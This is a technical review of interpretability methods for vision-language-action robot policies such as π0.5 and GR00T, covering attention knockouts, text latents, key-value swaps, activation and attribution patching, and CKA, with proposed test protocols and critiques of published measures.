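Attention knockout cuts a connection between tokens instead of copying a state. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) added a large negative number to chosen attention scores, which made the corresponding attention weights practically zero without changing the model's parameters or inputs. They applied this to π0.5 at every layer and ran 200 episodes per suite. The table gives success rates in percent.

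| What the knockout blocks | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action expert's access to the instruction words | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 86.0 |
| Action expert's access to all text tokens | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Action expert's access to the images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention between images and text in the backbone | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
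| Attention between images and text, and the expert's access to all text | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 cannot identify the task without the instruction, yet hiding all text from the action expert did not lower success. Blocking attention between images and text in the backbone lowered success to 11.5%, even though the expert could still attend to the instruction directly. The goal must therefore reach the expert mainly through the image tokens, which pick it up from the text inside the backbone.

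Shi and colleagues interpret the importance of the image tokens differently, concluding that π0.5 relies on a visual route to the action that limits the role of language. On LIBERO-Goal, however, that visual route also carries the instruction, so the action expert's insensitivity to the text tokens is weak evidence of how much the policy uses language.

This route could also explain why the depth of an edit matters. Grant and colleagues first tried edits at layers 9 and 13 of π0.5's backbone, which had no effect, and later found that edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. Layer 13 was a poor place to change the goal, even though their probe recovered the goal best there. An edit at layer 13 leaves only four layers in which the image tokens can take up the new goal, and it cannot change the keys and values that earlier layers have already produced.

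The last row of the table is a useful check because, with both connections cut, the instruction cannot affect the action. The success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long are within 2.3 percentage points of those Fang and colleagues measured by removing the language altogether, but the rate on LIBERO-Object is about 11 points lower.

The LIBERO-Long results also show that knockouts can be misleading. Blocking attention between images and text reduced success to zero, but hiding the text from the expert as well raised it to 71.5%. Text states computed without the images apparently disrupt the expert, so the zero does not measure how much the policy needs the instruction. Similarly, losing the instruction words does not explain most of the fall to 39.0% in the third row. Success was 86.0% when only the words were hidden, but 57.5% when only the marker that starts the text and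 the newline that ends it were hidden.

OpenVLA, which doesn't denoise, shows the opposite pattern. Its image tokens come before the text in a causal backbone, so they cannot encode the instruction. When Shi and colleagues hid the prompt from its action tokens, success fell to zero in every suite. The prompt also includes fixed wording around the instruction, so losing the goal may not be the only cause of the drop.

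Shi and colleagues note that knockouts test whether a connection is necessary, while activation patching can test whether a state is sufficient. On LIBERO-Goal, an early edit to π0.5's instruction states is sufficient to choose a trained task, and the exchange between those states and the image tokens is necessary for the instruction to have that effect.

### Text latents

The edits discussed so far restore tasks from the training set. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, used similar edits on π0 to combine parts of two tasks. The basic ingredient is a text latent, the average of the states at the text positions over every time step of 20 demonstrations of a task:

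T_l = average over demonstrations and time steps of h_l(text)

Each layer l has its own average, which contains a separate vector for each text position. To test whether a latent can substitute for the instruction, Li replaced every text token with a space and added the latent to the states at every hidden layer. The success rates below are percentages from 100 trials per suite, except in the first row, which gives π0's official results.

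| Input to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Spaces only | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Spaces plus text latent | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| Text decoded from the first-layer latent | 92 | 66 | 98 |

For the last row, Li matched each vector in the latent to the most similar vector in the model's vocabulary and used the resulting tokens as an ordinary prompt. Most of these prompts are unreadable to people. One decoded from the third layer kept "black" and "stove" from an instruction about a black bowl on a stove, but most of its other tokens were junk. π0 still completed 68% of the LIBERO-Spatial trials with the third-layer prompts, so it can often select a trained task from a few content words.

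To combine two tasks, Li kept the new task's instruction and added a changing mixture of their latents, T¹ and T². The published formula simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)·(T¹ − T²)

where α rises from 0 to 1 over the episode. At first the edit adds the first task and subtracts the second. Halfway through it is zero, and then it reverses. For example, one training task places cream cheese in a bowl and another moves the bowl to the top of a cabinet, but π0 failed when the cream cheese itself had to go on the cabinet. Blending can supply the first half of one task and the second half of the other.

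On 20 new tasks of this kind, blending raised π0's success rate from 9% to 83%. Replacing the new instruction with spaces while still blending the latents lowered the rate to 25%, so the words still contributed. Giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second's partway through reached 69% without editing its internal state, so familiar instructions given at the right time could produce most of the improvement. The same switch gave 0% on OpenVLA-OFT.

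The skills the latents activate seem to depend more on places than on objects. In one test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood during training and moved the bottle elsewhere within reach. Given the text latent and instruction embeddings for the wine bottle, π0 picked up the orange juice. In another test, just two instructions, one for each place where the target object could stand, gave 94% success across LIBERO-Object. When the target objects stood anywhere else, success fell to zero.

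This also affects what "goal" means in the steering experiments. Grant and colleagues computed and tested each edit in the same scene, with the objects in their usual places. An edit that encoded "the wine bottle" would therefore have had the same effect as one that encoded "the place where the bottle usually stands". Moving the objects after computing the edit would distinguish the two.

### Why a policy can ignore an instruction but obey an edit

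π0.5 completed only 13.2% of the counterfactual tasks in LIBERO-CF, yet a single direction in its backbone restored most of its success on LIBERO-Goal. These results don't contradict each other. The scenes in LIBERO-CF strongly suggest a training task, whereas the shared scene in LIBERO-Goal does not.

The same word can change a policy's action in one scene but not another. Suppose a policy takes the middle cup when a total score is positive and the left cup when it is negative. The scene contributes +3 because most demonstrations used the middle cup, and the word "left" contributes −1. The total is +2, so the robot still takes the middle cup. In a scene that contributes only +0.5, the same word brings the total to −0.5, and the robot takes the left cup. An edit along the instruction's direction that is four times as strong as the word contributes −4, enough to make the robot take the left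 cup in both scenes. This would show that the later layers can respond to that direction, but not that the word determines the action in the first scene.

The strength of an edit therefore affects what it shows. The patch on π0.5 uses averages of states that occur with the true instruction and works almost as well as the instruction, which is good evidence that the policy normally uses those states on LIBERO-Goal. For the single direction, Grant and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the length of each token's vector but do not compare it with how much the states naturally differ between instructions. They check how unusual the edited states are only for injections into the action expert. Li adds a full average state at every hidden layer. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so the total may be much larger than anything an instruction produces.

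Copying every state that depends on instruction B into a run with instruction A, at every layer and for the same images, exactly reproduces the run with B. If B doesn't change the policy's actions, the patch won't either. An edit can therefore succeed where the words fail only if it differs from what the words produce on those images, for example by being stronger or by using information from another scene or moment.

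To test whether the instruction's effect is simply too weak, a tester can record the backbone's states for instructions A and B on identical images, then run the policy with A while adding c times the difference (B minus A) to its states. At c = 1, the added change is as large as the one normally produced by replacing A with B. If the robot switches to B's task only at c = 3, and a random change of the same size doesn't cause the switch, then the backbone encodes the goal and the rest of the policy can act on it, but the ordinary instruction is too weak to outweigh the scene.

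## Swapping the instruction's keys and values that the action expert reads

Editing the backbone can steer a policy to a goal, but a change at layer 2 also alters the stored keys and values of every later layer, so the edit doesn't show where the action expert reads the goal from. A more direct test is to leave the backbone unchanged and replace some of its stored keys and values with those computed under another instruction.

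This test suits models such as π0.5 because everything the expert learns about the instruction comes through the stored keys and values. Izzo and colleagues give the formula for the entries at layer i:

K_i = RoPE(W_K,i · P)  and  V_i = W_V,i · P

Here P is the layer's normalised input, W_K,i and W_V,i are learned matrices, and RoPE (rotary positional encoding) rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A token's key and value at one layer come from the same vector, so swapping both replaces everything the matching expert layer receives from that token. The formula also implies that the output of the last backbone layer never reaches the expert, so a probe trained on that output examines information that cannot affect the action.

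*AdaVLA* (Han, Han and Yi, 2026) describes the same connection for the π series, SmolVLA and X-VLA. A brief search found no published experiment that swaps an instruction's stored keys and values in any VLA, so the protocol below is a proposal derived from the architecture. The closest published experiments use models that produce text.

### The procedure

1. Save one observation, and choose instructions A and B that have equal token counts and lead to different actions.
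2. Run the backbone on the same images under each instruction, and store both sets of keys and values.
3. Copy A's set and overwrite chosen entries with B's. Each entry is the key or the value of one token at one layer.
4. Draw N noise arrays. From each array, run the action expert with A's set, B's set and the mixed set, which gives the chunks a_n, b_n and m_n.
5. Measure how far the mixed set moves the chunk towards B's result:

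share = Σ (m_n − a_n)·(b_n − a_n) / Σ ‖b_n − a_n‖²

The share is 0 if the policy acts as it does under A and 1 if it acts as it does under B. The chunk can also move in a direction unrelated to B, which suggests that the mixture has disrupted the expert. The average length of m_n − a_n − share·(b_n − a_n) measures this movement. If A and B send the hand to different objects, the tester should also count how many noise arrays lead to B's object. If A and B produce nearly the same actions, the share's denominator is close to zero and there is no effect to trace.

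A tester can use the mixed set at every denoising step to measure the total effect, or at only some steps to find out when the instruction matters.

Each new mixture takes little extra compute because the backbone doesn't run again. Swapping keys, values or both, at instruction or image positions, in one of π0's 18 layers at a time gives 108 mixtures. At π0's measured speed, running all 108 with 50 noise arrays each takes about two and a half minutes for one observation.

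Two swaps have known results. Replacing all of A's entries with B's must reproduce B's action chunk, and replacing A's entries with a freshly computed copy of A's must change nothing. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports the second check for swaps of stored image keys and values in a model that counts objects. All 59 self-swaps gave the same text as no swap. But when the program continued from a fixed beginning without any swap, the text matched ordinary generation in only 68 of 96 cases in one condition and 74 of 93 in the other. A tester should therefore produce the baseline for A with the same code that loads the swapped entries, so that software differences aren't mistaken for effects of the instruction.

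### Keys, values and layers

Keys determine how much the action tokens attend to a position, and values determine what they receive from it. Suppose one instruction token has an attention weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 under instruction A, and a weight of 0.6 and a value of 3 under instruction B. It contributes 0.2 under A and 1.8 under B. Starting from A, swapping in only B's key gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and swapping in only B's value gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Each swap alone produces a quarter of the change, and the remaining half appears only when both are swapped.

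It therefore makes sense to swap keys and values together first, and separately only where the joint swap has a clear effect. The expert also never received a key from B with a value from A in training, so a failure to move towards B is weaker evidence than a success.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) tested keys and values separately in a language model that was choosing a number. An edit to the model's internal state left the first digit at 1 but changed the model's preference for what came next. The study swapped stored keys and values between runs with and without the edit. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the edit's effect, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. The split could easily differ in a robot policy, for example if the instruction acts mainly by directing the expert's attention to one part of the image.

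When only one layer is swapped, A's entries in the other layers may outweigh it, so a small effect at every single layer isn't evidence that the stored entries don't matter. Swapping bands of layers, such as 1–6, 7–12 and 13–18, makes this mistake less likely. Starting from B's set and putting A's entries back one band at a time also helps, because a band that adds little by itself may still be necessary. *When Every Choice Is Correct* tested three windows of two layers in both directions. The most influential window accounted for about 68% of the difference each way, although the rest of the stored entries mattered too.

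Swapping the stored keys and values in a band of layers would show whether the expert uses those layers to get the goal. A backbone edit at the same depth is less specific, because an edit at layer 2 can work even if the expert picks up the goal from much later layers.

### When the image states contain the instruction

The images are identical under A and B, so any difference between the two sets of keys and values at an image position comes from the instruction. Swapping the keys and values at the image positions therefore transfers only the instruction's effect on the image states.

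In π0 and π0.5, image tokens can attend to the text, so most of the instruction's effect may reach the action expert through the image tokens' keys and values, as Shi and colleagues' knockouts on LIBERO-Goal suggest. A tester who swapped only the keys and values at the instruction positions might see almost no change in the actions and wrongly conclude that the instruction has no influence.

In a causal backbone with the images first, swapping the keys and values at every position from the instruction onwards captures the instruction's whole effect. If one camera image comes before the instruction and another after it, only the later image's keys and values can contain information from the instruction.

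The tester can tell which case applies by subtracting A's stored keys and values from B's at every image position. If the differences are no larger than rounding error at every layer, the instruction hasn't reached the image states. At the first layer, the differences should be zero even in π0.5, because attention has not yet mixed the tokens. Any difference there points to a bug.

### A two-by-two test

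The tester needs four runs from each noise array to separate the two routes. Suppose instruction A is "pick up the middle cup" and instruction B is "pick up the left cup". The table gives invented results for how far the hand moves towards B's result, averaged over the noise arrays.

| | Image positions from A | Image positions from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction positions from A** | 0 cm | 5 cm |
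| **Instruction positions from B** | 3 cm | 10 cm |

Swapping the instruction positions adds 3 cm when the image positions come from A and 5 cm when they come from B. The average, 4 cm, is the main effect of the instruction positions. Swapping the image positions adds 5 cm or 7 cm, depending on the source of the instruction positions, so their main effect is 6 cm. The two main effects always add up to the total, which is 10 cm here.

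The interaction is the movement that requires both swaps:

10 − 3 − 5 + 0 = 2 cm

Some textbooks halve this number, so a report should include the formula.

If the four results were 0, 9, 9 and 10 cm instead, the interaction would be −8 cm, because either route alone would produce 9 of the 10 cm.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that the network does more than add the two routes' contributions. Suppose the hand goes to the left cup only when a total score exceeds 2.5, and that swapping the instruction positions adds 1 to the score while swapping the image positions adds 2. Only both swaps together exceed the threshold, so the hand moves 0 cm with no swap or either swap alone, and 10 cm with both. The interaction is 10 cm even though the two contributions to the score are just added together. The interaction is easier to interpret when the hand's position shifts gradually than when it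 jumps between objects.

Estimating the interaction also requires more data. If the four averages have independent errors of the same size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so equal precision takes four times as many noise arrays. Calculating the interaction for each array before averaging can cancel some of the variation from the shared noise.

### Token positions, padding and robot state

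Different token counts cause a problem even when the swapped entries are correct. In VLAFlow, a set of policies that Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) built to compare training methods, the action tokens take the positions immediately after the prompt. If B has one more token than A, the action tokens are one position further from every image token in B's run than in A's. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on that distance, so no position for the action tokens in a mixed set matches both runs.

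The easiest solution is to pick instructions of equal length. In LIBERO-Goal, "put the wine bottle on the rack" and "put the cream cheese in the bowl" have seven words each and require different first movements. The tester still has to count tokens, because one word can be several tokens. If no pair matches, a paraphrase of one instruction may have the right length, as long as it doesn't change the actions.

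Some programs pad every prompt to a fixed length and mask the unused positions, so the two stored sets have the same shape even when the instructions differ in length. If the mixed set uses A's mask with B's entries, the expert may miss B's last word or attend to padding.

The two groups of positions must also cover the whole prefix, or swapping both won't reproduce B's chunk. Prompts often contain fixed text, separators and descriptions of the robot, and the states at these tokens can change with the instruction too. Shi and colleagues' knockouts on LIBERO-Long showed that these tokens can matter. The tester can include them with the instruction or treat them as a third group, but a third group raises the number of runs per noise array from four to eight.

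Robot state belongs with these tokens when the software writes it into the prompt. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) converts each number in the robot's state into one of 256 tokens and appends these to the prompt. The numbers are the same under A and B, but the state tokens' stored keys and values can differ because these tokens may attend to the instruction. *A1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the state next to the noisy actions, outside the stored prefix, so the prefix has no state entries to swap.

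Some programs also store other results that depend on the instruction. Two versions of VLAFlow add tokens for a visual forecast to the action expert. These tokens attend to the backbone's stored keys and values once, and the program then reuses the tokens' own keys and values for all denoising steps. If the tester swaps the backbone's entries after that point, the forecast tokens' keys and values still reflect A's instruction. The tester has to make the swap first and then recompute everything that follows.

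A1 can stop the backbone early when successive layers produce similar actions, so the runs with instructions A and B could stop at different depths and store sets of keys and values that don't match. A1 also starts denoising at each new layer from the previous layer's actions instead of from fresh noise. Both features should be off during the test.

### Running the swap through a whole task

To test whether one route alone can determine the task, the tester can repeat the swap in every control cycle. If the robot picks up the left cup when only the keys and values at the image positions come from B, the image states can supply the goal even when the instruction states encode a different one.

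Both sets of keys and values must come from the current images. *CrossVLA* (2026) reused π0.5's stored keys and values from earlier moments whenever the new images looked similar enough. The policy failed in all three trials with reuse and succeeded in the only trial without it. Four trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a good reason not to use old entries. A second backbone pass makes π0's cycle about 44% longer if the two passes share the encoded images. The action expert needs to run only on the mixed set, because the robot executes only that set's chunk.

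### Adapting the test to GR00T

In GR00T's action expert, each cross-attention layer normally computes its own keys and values from the backbone's output embeddings, so the backbone doesn't supply a separate set from each of its layers. The simplest version of the test swaps these embeddings by token position, which affects every expert layer that reads them.

To test layers separately, or keys separately from values, the tester computes both versions of the keys and values inside each cross-attention layer and combines them there. In GR00T N1.7, swapping instruction positions should change nothing at the layers where the mask blocks the instruction tokens. If the program mixes the embeddings again after the backbone, the tester should swap the output of that step, because the mixing could carry text information into the image positions.

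*ActionCache* (2026) reports that the backbone embeddings in GR00T N1.6, the preceding version, contain no robot-state features. In that case, the test needs no third group for the state.

### Adapting the test to MolmoAct2

MolmoAct2's action expert has 36 layers, each of which uses the keys and values from the matching backbone layer. Before the expert attends to them, learned matrices convert them to the expert's own size:

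K̃ = P_K · K  and  Ṽ = P_V · V

The conversion treats each token separately, so swapping whole tokens before or after it gives the same result. But the standard version joins all of a token's attention heads before converting them, so a tester who wants to swap a single backbone head has to do it before the conversion. MolmoAct2 also stores some of the converted results to save time, and the program has to recompute them after a swap made before the conversion.

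Fang, Duan and colleagues trained a variant that passes hidden states to the expert instead of keys and values. It averaged 94.0% on LIBERO, compared with 95.9% for the standard connection under the same training. These scores don't measure how much either version uses the instruction, but a tester could use the two versions to compare swapping hidden states with swapping keys and values on otherwise similar policies.

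In MolmoAct2-Think, a version that predicts depth before acting, the instruction can also affect the actions through depth. The depth tokens come after the instruction, so both the predicted depths and their stored keys and values may change with the wording. A tester can remove the first difference by forcing the same depth tokens in both runs, and isolate the second by treating the depth positions as a separate group in the swap. The model also scales the depth keys and values with a gate, which it calculates from the average of the values of all other tokens, so swapping the instruction's values can change how the expert uses depth unless the tester holds the gate fixed.

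### Adapting the test to MambaAct

*MambaAct* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps π0.5's backbone but replaces its action expert with one about a tenth the size, which doesn't attend to the backbone's tokens. A compressor turns the backbone's output into 64 context tokens (44 from the images, 16 from the text and 4 from the whole prefix). It then averages them into a single vector z, which sets a scale, a shift and a gate in each of the expert's four blocks.

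The expert therefore has no token positions to swap, and replacing all of z reproduces the run with B. The tester can instead swap groups of the 64 context tokens just before the compressor averages them. The changes from the three groups then add up exactly in z, so any interaction between their effects on the actions must arise inside the expert.

When all 64 tokens are in use, the 16 text tokens have a quarter of the weight in the average. The instruction can have more than a quarter of the influence, because the image tokens can attend to the text in the backbone that produces them. Equal token counts still matter because the compressor averages consecutive stretches of the instruction, so an extra word can change which words it averages together.

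The tester can find out which part of the expert uses the instruction by giving B's version of z to only one of the four blocks, or by replacing only the scale, the shift or the gate.

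## Patching inside the action expert

Swapping the stored keys and values changes the action expert's input. A tester can find out what the expert does with that input by overwriting the expert's own states while it turns noise into an action chunk. Two published studies do this. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction and then restored the original states one layer at a time. Grant and colleagues replaced the states in the expert's last two layers with states recorded during a different task. The replacement had far larger effects than the restoration, but it is weaker evidence about language.

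### Restoring one layer at a time

Wulff and Cangelosi used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO-10. They sampled 10,000 time steps from 378 demonstrations of its ten tasks. For each step, they compared a clean run using the original instruction with a corrupted run using a changed one. They changed instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, reversing a direction, replacing each noun with the name of an absent object (such as "kayak" or "toaster"), and replacing the whole instruction with an empty string.

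Their patch copies a clean state into the corrupted run immediately after a layer's attention output, before the layer's feed-forward network. The effect of the patch is

effect = M(clean state restored) − M(corrupted run)

Here M is the flow-matching loss, the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the velocity that leads to the original demonstration. The later layers still attend to the changed instruction, so restoring one early layer cannot undo all of its effects.

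Activation patching needs an extra run for every location, so Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching, which estimates the same effects with less computation, to cover all layers. They then checked some layers with activation patching. The table shows the pattern in the estimates, with layers numbered from 0.

| | π0.5 (18 layers) | GR00T N1.7 (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the largest effects | The earliest, those around 6, and some after 12 | 0 to 10, with peaks at odd-numbered layers |
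| Reversed direction | Largest early effect, peaking at layer 1 | Largest early effect, peaking at layers 3, 5 and 7 |
| Absent object | Smaller effect than changing the verb | About the same effect as a synonym or general word |
| Verbs compared with nouns | Verbs matter slightly more | Nouns matter more |

In GR00T N1.7, the peaks come one layer after each cross-attention layer. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that layer 5 stands out because layer 4 is one of the few that can attend to the instruction tokens. They treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis, since the two models differ in many other ways. In the late layers, the empty string had the largest effect.

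With absent objects, the predictions matched the original demonstration about as well as they did after a harmless rewording, although the researchers had expected a large effect. This fits the ICBench results, where π0.5 nearly always completed the original task despite a false description. But most LIBERO-10 scenes suggest a single task, so the result may not hold where several tasks are equally plausible.

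The reversed-direction condition includes only instructions with a directional word, so it covers fewer tasks than the others. Part of its larger effect could come from those tasks rather than from the reversal itself. Comparing all five changes on the same time steps would remove this doubt.

### A higher loss can mean that the policy obeyed

The loss always uses the original demonstration as the correct answer. That is reasonable when a word is replaced with a synonym, but not when "the left plate" becomes "the right plate".

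Suppose an action is one number, −1 for the left plate and +1 for the right. The demonstration went left, and the new instruction says right. At flow time 0, the error in the velocity equals the error in the action that the velocity points to, so the losses are easy to calculate:

| What the policy does when told "right" | Action | Loss against the original demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | −1 | 0 |
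| Stops halfway | 0 | 1 |
| Obeys | +1 | 4 |
| Overshoots to the left | −3 | 4 |

A policy that ignores the new word gets the best score, while one that follows it scores the same as one that moves wildly in the wrong direction. The large effect of reversed directions could therefore reflect good instruction following, disruption, or both.

The signs of the effects are also hard to use, so it is safer to compare their sizes. Under the printed formula, restoring a helpful state lowers the loss and gives a negative number. Yet Wulff and Cangelosi interpret negative values in the last layers as cases where the corrupted instruction happened to bring the prediction closer to the demonstration. The formula would give a positive number in those cases.

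When the task changes, a better measure is how far the patch moves the prediction under instruction B towards the prediction under instruction A. This measure uses the same projection as the share for swapped keys and values, and doesn't need a demonstration.

### Noise and flow time in the comparison

In their equations, Wulff and Cangelosi draw flow time uniformly between 0 and 1 and the starting noise from a standard normal distribution. They set every random seed to 42, but don't say whether the clean and corrupted runs share the same noise and flow time. A fixed seed makes the experiment repeatable, but successive draws within it still differ. If each run had its own noise, the clean and corrupted states would differ because of the noise as well as the corruption, and the patch would transfer both effects.

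This test has a second problem, even if the noise was shared. It gives the expert the training blend of noise and the demonstrated action. At t = 0.8 the blend is mostly that action, so the expert can predict the rest with little help from the instruction. When a policy generates an action under a changed instruction, that instruction has already influenced the partly denoised chunk through the earlier steps. The test leaves out this accumulated influence, so it probably underestimates the instruction's effect at late flow times.

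### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Let a be a state in the corrupted run and δ the difference between the clean state and a. The exact effect of restoring the clean state is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion writes this as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where g is the gradient of M at a, and the matrix H describes how that gradient changes as the state moves. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass give g·δ for every layer and token at once.

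The estimate is exact if M changes linearly between the two states, but it can be far off if M curves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the function 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993. The gradient is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1, where the curve has flattened. The estimate is therefore about five times too large if it uses the gradient at x = 0, and about 30 times too small if it uses the gradient at x = 1.

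Attention can flatten out in the same way. Once a token receives nearly all the attention, small changes to its key barely affect the result, but replacing the key altogether might change it much more. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a cause of false negatives, where attribution patching misses a state that matters.

The squared loss adds an error of its own, even if the network is perfectly linear. Let r be the error in the corrupted run's velocity, and d the change in velocity that the patch produces. Then

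‖r + d‖² − ‖r‖² = 2·r·d + ‖d‖²

Attribution patching gives only 2·r·d. If the patch removes the error completely, so d = −r, the true effect is −‖r‖² and the estimate is −2‖r‖², twice as large. If d is at right angles to r, the estimate is zero even though the prediction has changed. A measure that depends linearly on the velocity, such as the projection described above, avoids this particular problem.

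### Why the estimate worked for GR00T but not for π0.5

For GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects of activation patching had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and the rank correlation was 0.097. The p-values that Wulff and Cangelosi report imply about 63 pairs of estimated and measured effects for π0.5. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, far below the value for GR00T.

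Reversed directions produced the worst mismatches. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found strongly negative effects, at least about 40 times as large in magnitude. Excluding reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but barely changed r. The layer pattern is therefore well supported for GR00T, but for π0.5 only at the layers that Wulff and Cangelosi also tested with activation patching.

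They suggest that the linear estimate gets worse further from the output because more non-linear steps follow. But depth alone can't explain the contrast, since GR00T N1.7's action expert has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18. The contrast may also arise because π0.5's image, instruction and action tokens compete for attention in the same layer, whereas GR00T handles the backbone's tokens and the action tokens in separate layers. No published experiment tests this. Low numerical precision could also contribute, because both checkpoints ran at their released precision, which can differ between components.

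Similar problems occur in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between the two methods (R² = 0.27), and attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the patched component's, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

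Zhang and Wang propose a score that flags unreliable estimates without running the patch:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|g·δ|)

A score near 1 means that the neglected second-order term is as large as the estimate. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), moving from x = 0 to x = 1, the score is 2.5. Adding the second-order term in one step changes the estimate from 5 to −7.5, which is even further from the true value of 0.993. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each gives 0.79, and ten steps give 0.95. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%, but nobody appears to have tried it on a VLA.

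A simpler check is to apply only a small fraction of δ, such as 1%, and compare the measured change with the estimate. If they agree for the small patch but not for the full one, the cause is curvature. If they disagree even for the small patch, the more likely causes are a bug, unmatched noise or rounding.

### Representation similarity can stay high while the action changes

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much the expert's states changed, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The calculation puts the states for all samples into two matrices, X for the clean runs and Y for the corrupted ones, with one row per sample. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) is

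CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the samples have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both matrices, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions had some of the largest attribution effects but left CKA comparatively unchanged. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that directional words lie close together in the model's embedding space. But CKA does not detect some changes that can strongly affect the action.

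CKA cannot detect a constant shift. *MIPIC* (2026) explains that centring removes the effect of the mean, so adding the same vector to every state leaves CKA at exactly 1. Such a shift can matter, since adding a single direction to π0.5's backbone was enough to make the robot do a chosen task.

CKA also ignores rotations and reflections. Suppose a state is −1 for "left" instructions and +1 for "right" instructions. Reversing the direction in every instruction turns X into −X. Every action changes sides, but CKA is still 1 because samples that were alike are still alike. This could explain part of the GR00T result without any assumption about word embeddings.

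The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes less extreme cases, in which CKA stayed high after a modification had lowered a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that the opposite error is also possible, because irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

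Given that second weakness, π0.5's high CKA for most changes of wording would be surprising if the clean and corrupted runs had started from different noise. This hints at the missing detail, that the runs shared the same starting noise. The average distance between paired clean and corrupted states is a useful addition to CKA, because it detects both shifts and reflections.

### Cross-task injection and the override rate

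Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded the expert's states while π0.5 successfully did task A. Then they ran task B, with B's scene and instruction, and at every time step overwrote the expert's states with those recorded from task A. The patch covered all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17, the last two of 18.

To decide which task the robot followed, they compared its actions with those from ordinary runs of A and B. For time step t, let

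Δ_t = cos(injected action, A's action) − cos(injected action, B's action)

A positive value means that the action points more in A's direction than in B's. The override rate is the share of positive values after leaving out ties, which are the steps where Δ_t lies between −0.05 and 0.05:

override rate = P(Δ_t > 0.05, given |Δ_t| > 0.05)

The formula is calculated over steps, although Grant and colleagues present the π0.5 result as a share of episodes. The version that includes ties is P(Δ_t > 0) over all steps. The table gives both versions as percentages.

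| Policy | Ties left out | Ties included | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.3 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | no tie band |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (hand velocity) | 5.6 (hand velocity) |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 (hand velocity) | 32.7 (hand velocity) |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising) | 96.4 | 77.9 | 20.9 |

Leaving out ties can make a weak effect look almost universal. X-VLA's 99.8% covers only the 40% of steps that were not ties. When Grant and colleagues included the ties and still compared actions, its rate was 39.5%. For GR00T N1.5, ties explain little of the fall from 57.0% to 6.7%, which is mainly because the lower figure is based on the hand's velocity instead of the policy's actions.

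SmolVLA's 52.1% is not directly comparable with π0.5's 99.6% either. It averages two experiments, one that injected states into the expert (78.6%) and one into the backbone (25.6%). The patch was also weaker because, for software reasons, it replaced only what each layer's feed-forward network added to the state. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its alternating attention layers, but the weaker patch could explain some of it. GR00T N1.5's average also combines widely varying results, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on LIBERO-Long.

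The override rate measures only which of two tasks the robot's actions resemble more, so even for π0.5, a high rate doesn't mean that the robot copied A's path closely. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of A's recorded states, the override rate was still 87.0% in 54 episodes. They also compared the shapes of the hand's paths, allowing for differences in timing. By that measure, the path was closer to A's in 90.7% of 270 LIBERO-Goal episodes, but in only 45.8% of 24 LIBERO-Long episodes.

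### Why overwriting the last layers fixes the motion

After layer 17, the expert only normalises the state and converts it to a velocity. Replacing that layer's entire output with A's therefore replaces the velocity with A's, whatever the images or the instruction. Let ε_A and ε_B be the starting noise in the two runs, and a_A the action chunk recorded for A. A's velocities add up to a_A − ε_A, so the chunk in the injected run is

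ε_B + (a_A − ε_A) = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

If the two runs share their noise, the result is exactly A's chunk. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. With fresh noise, the chunk differed from A's by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although the length of the action was only 1.03.

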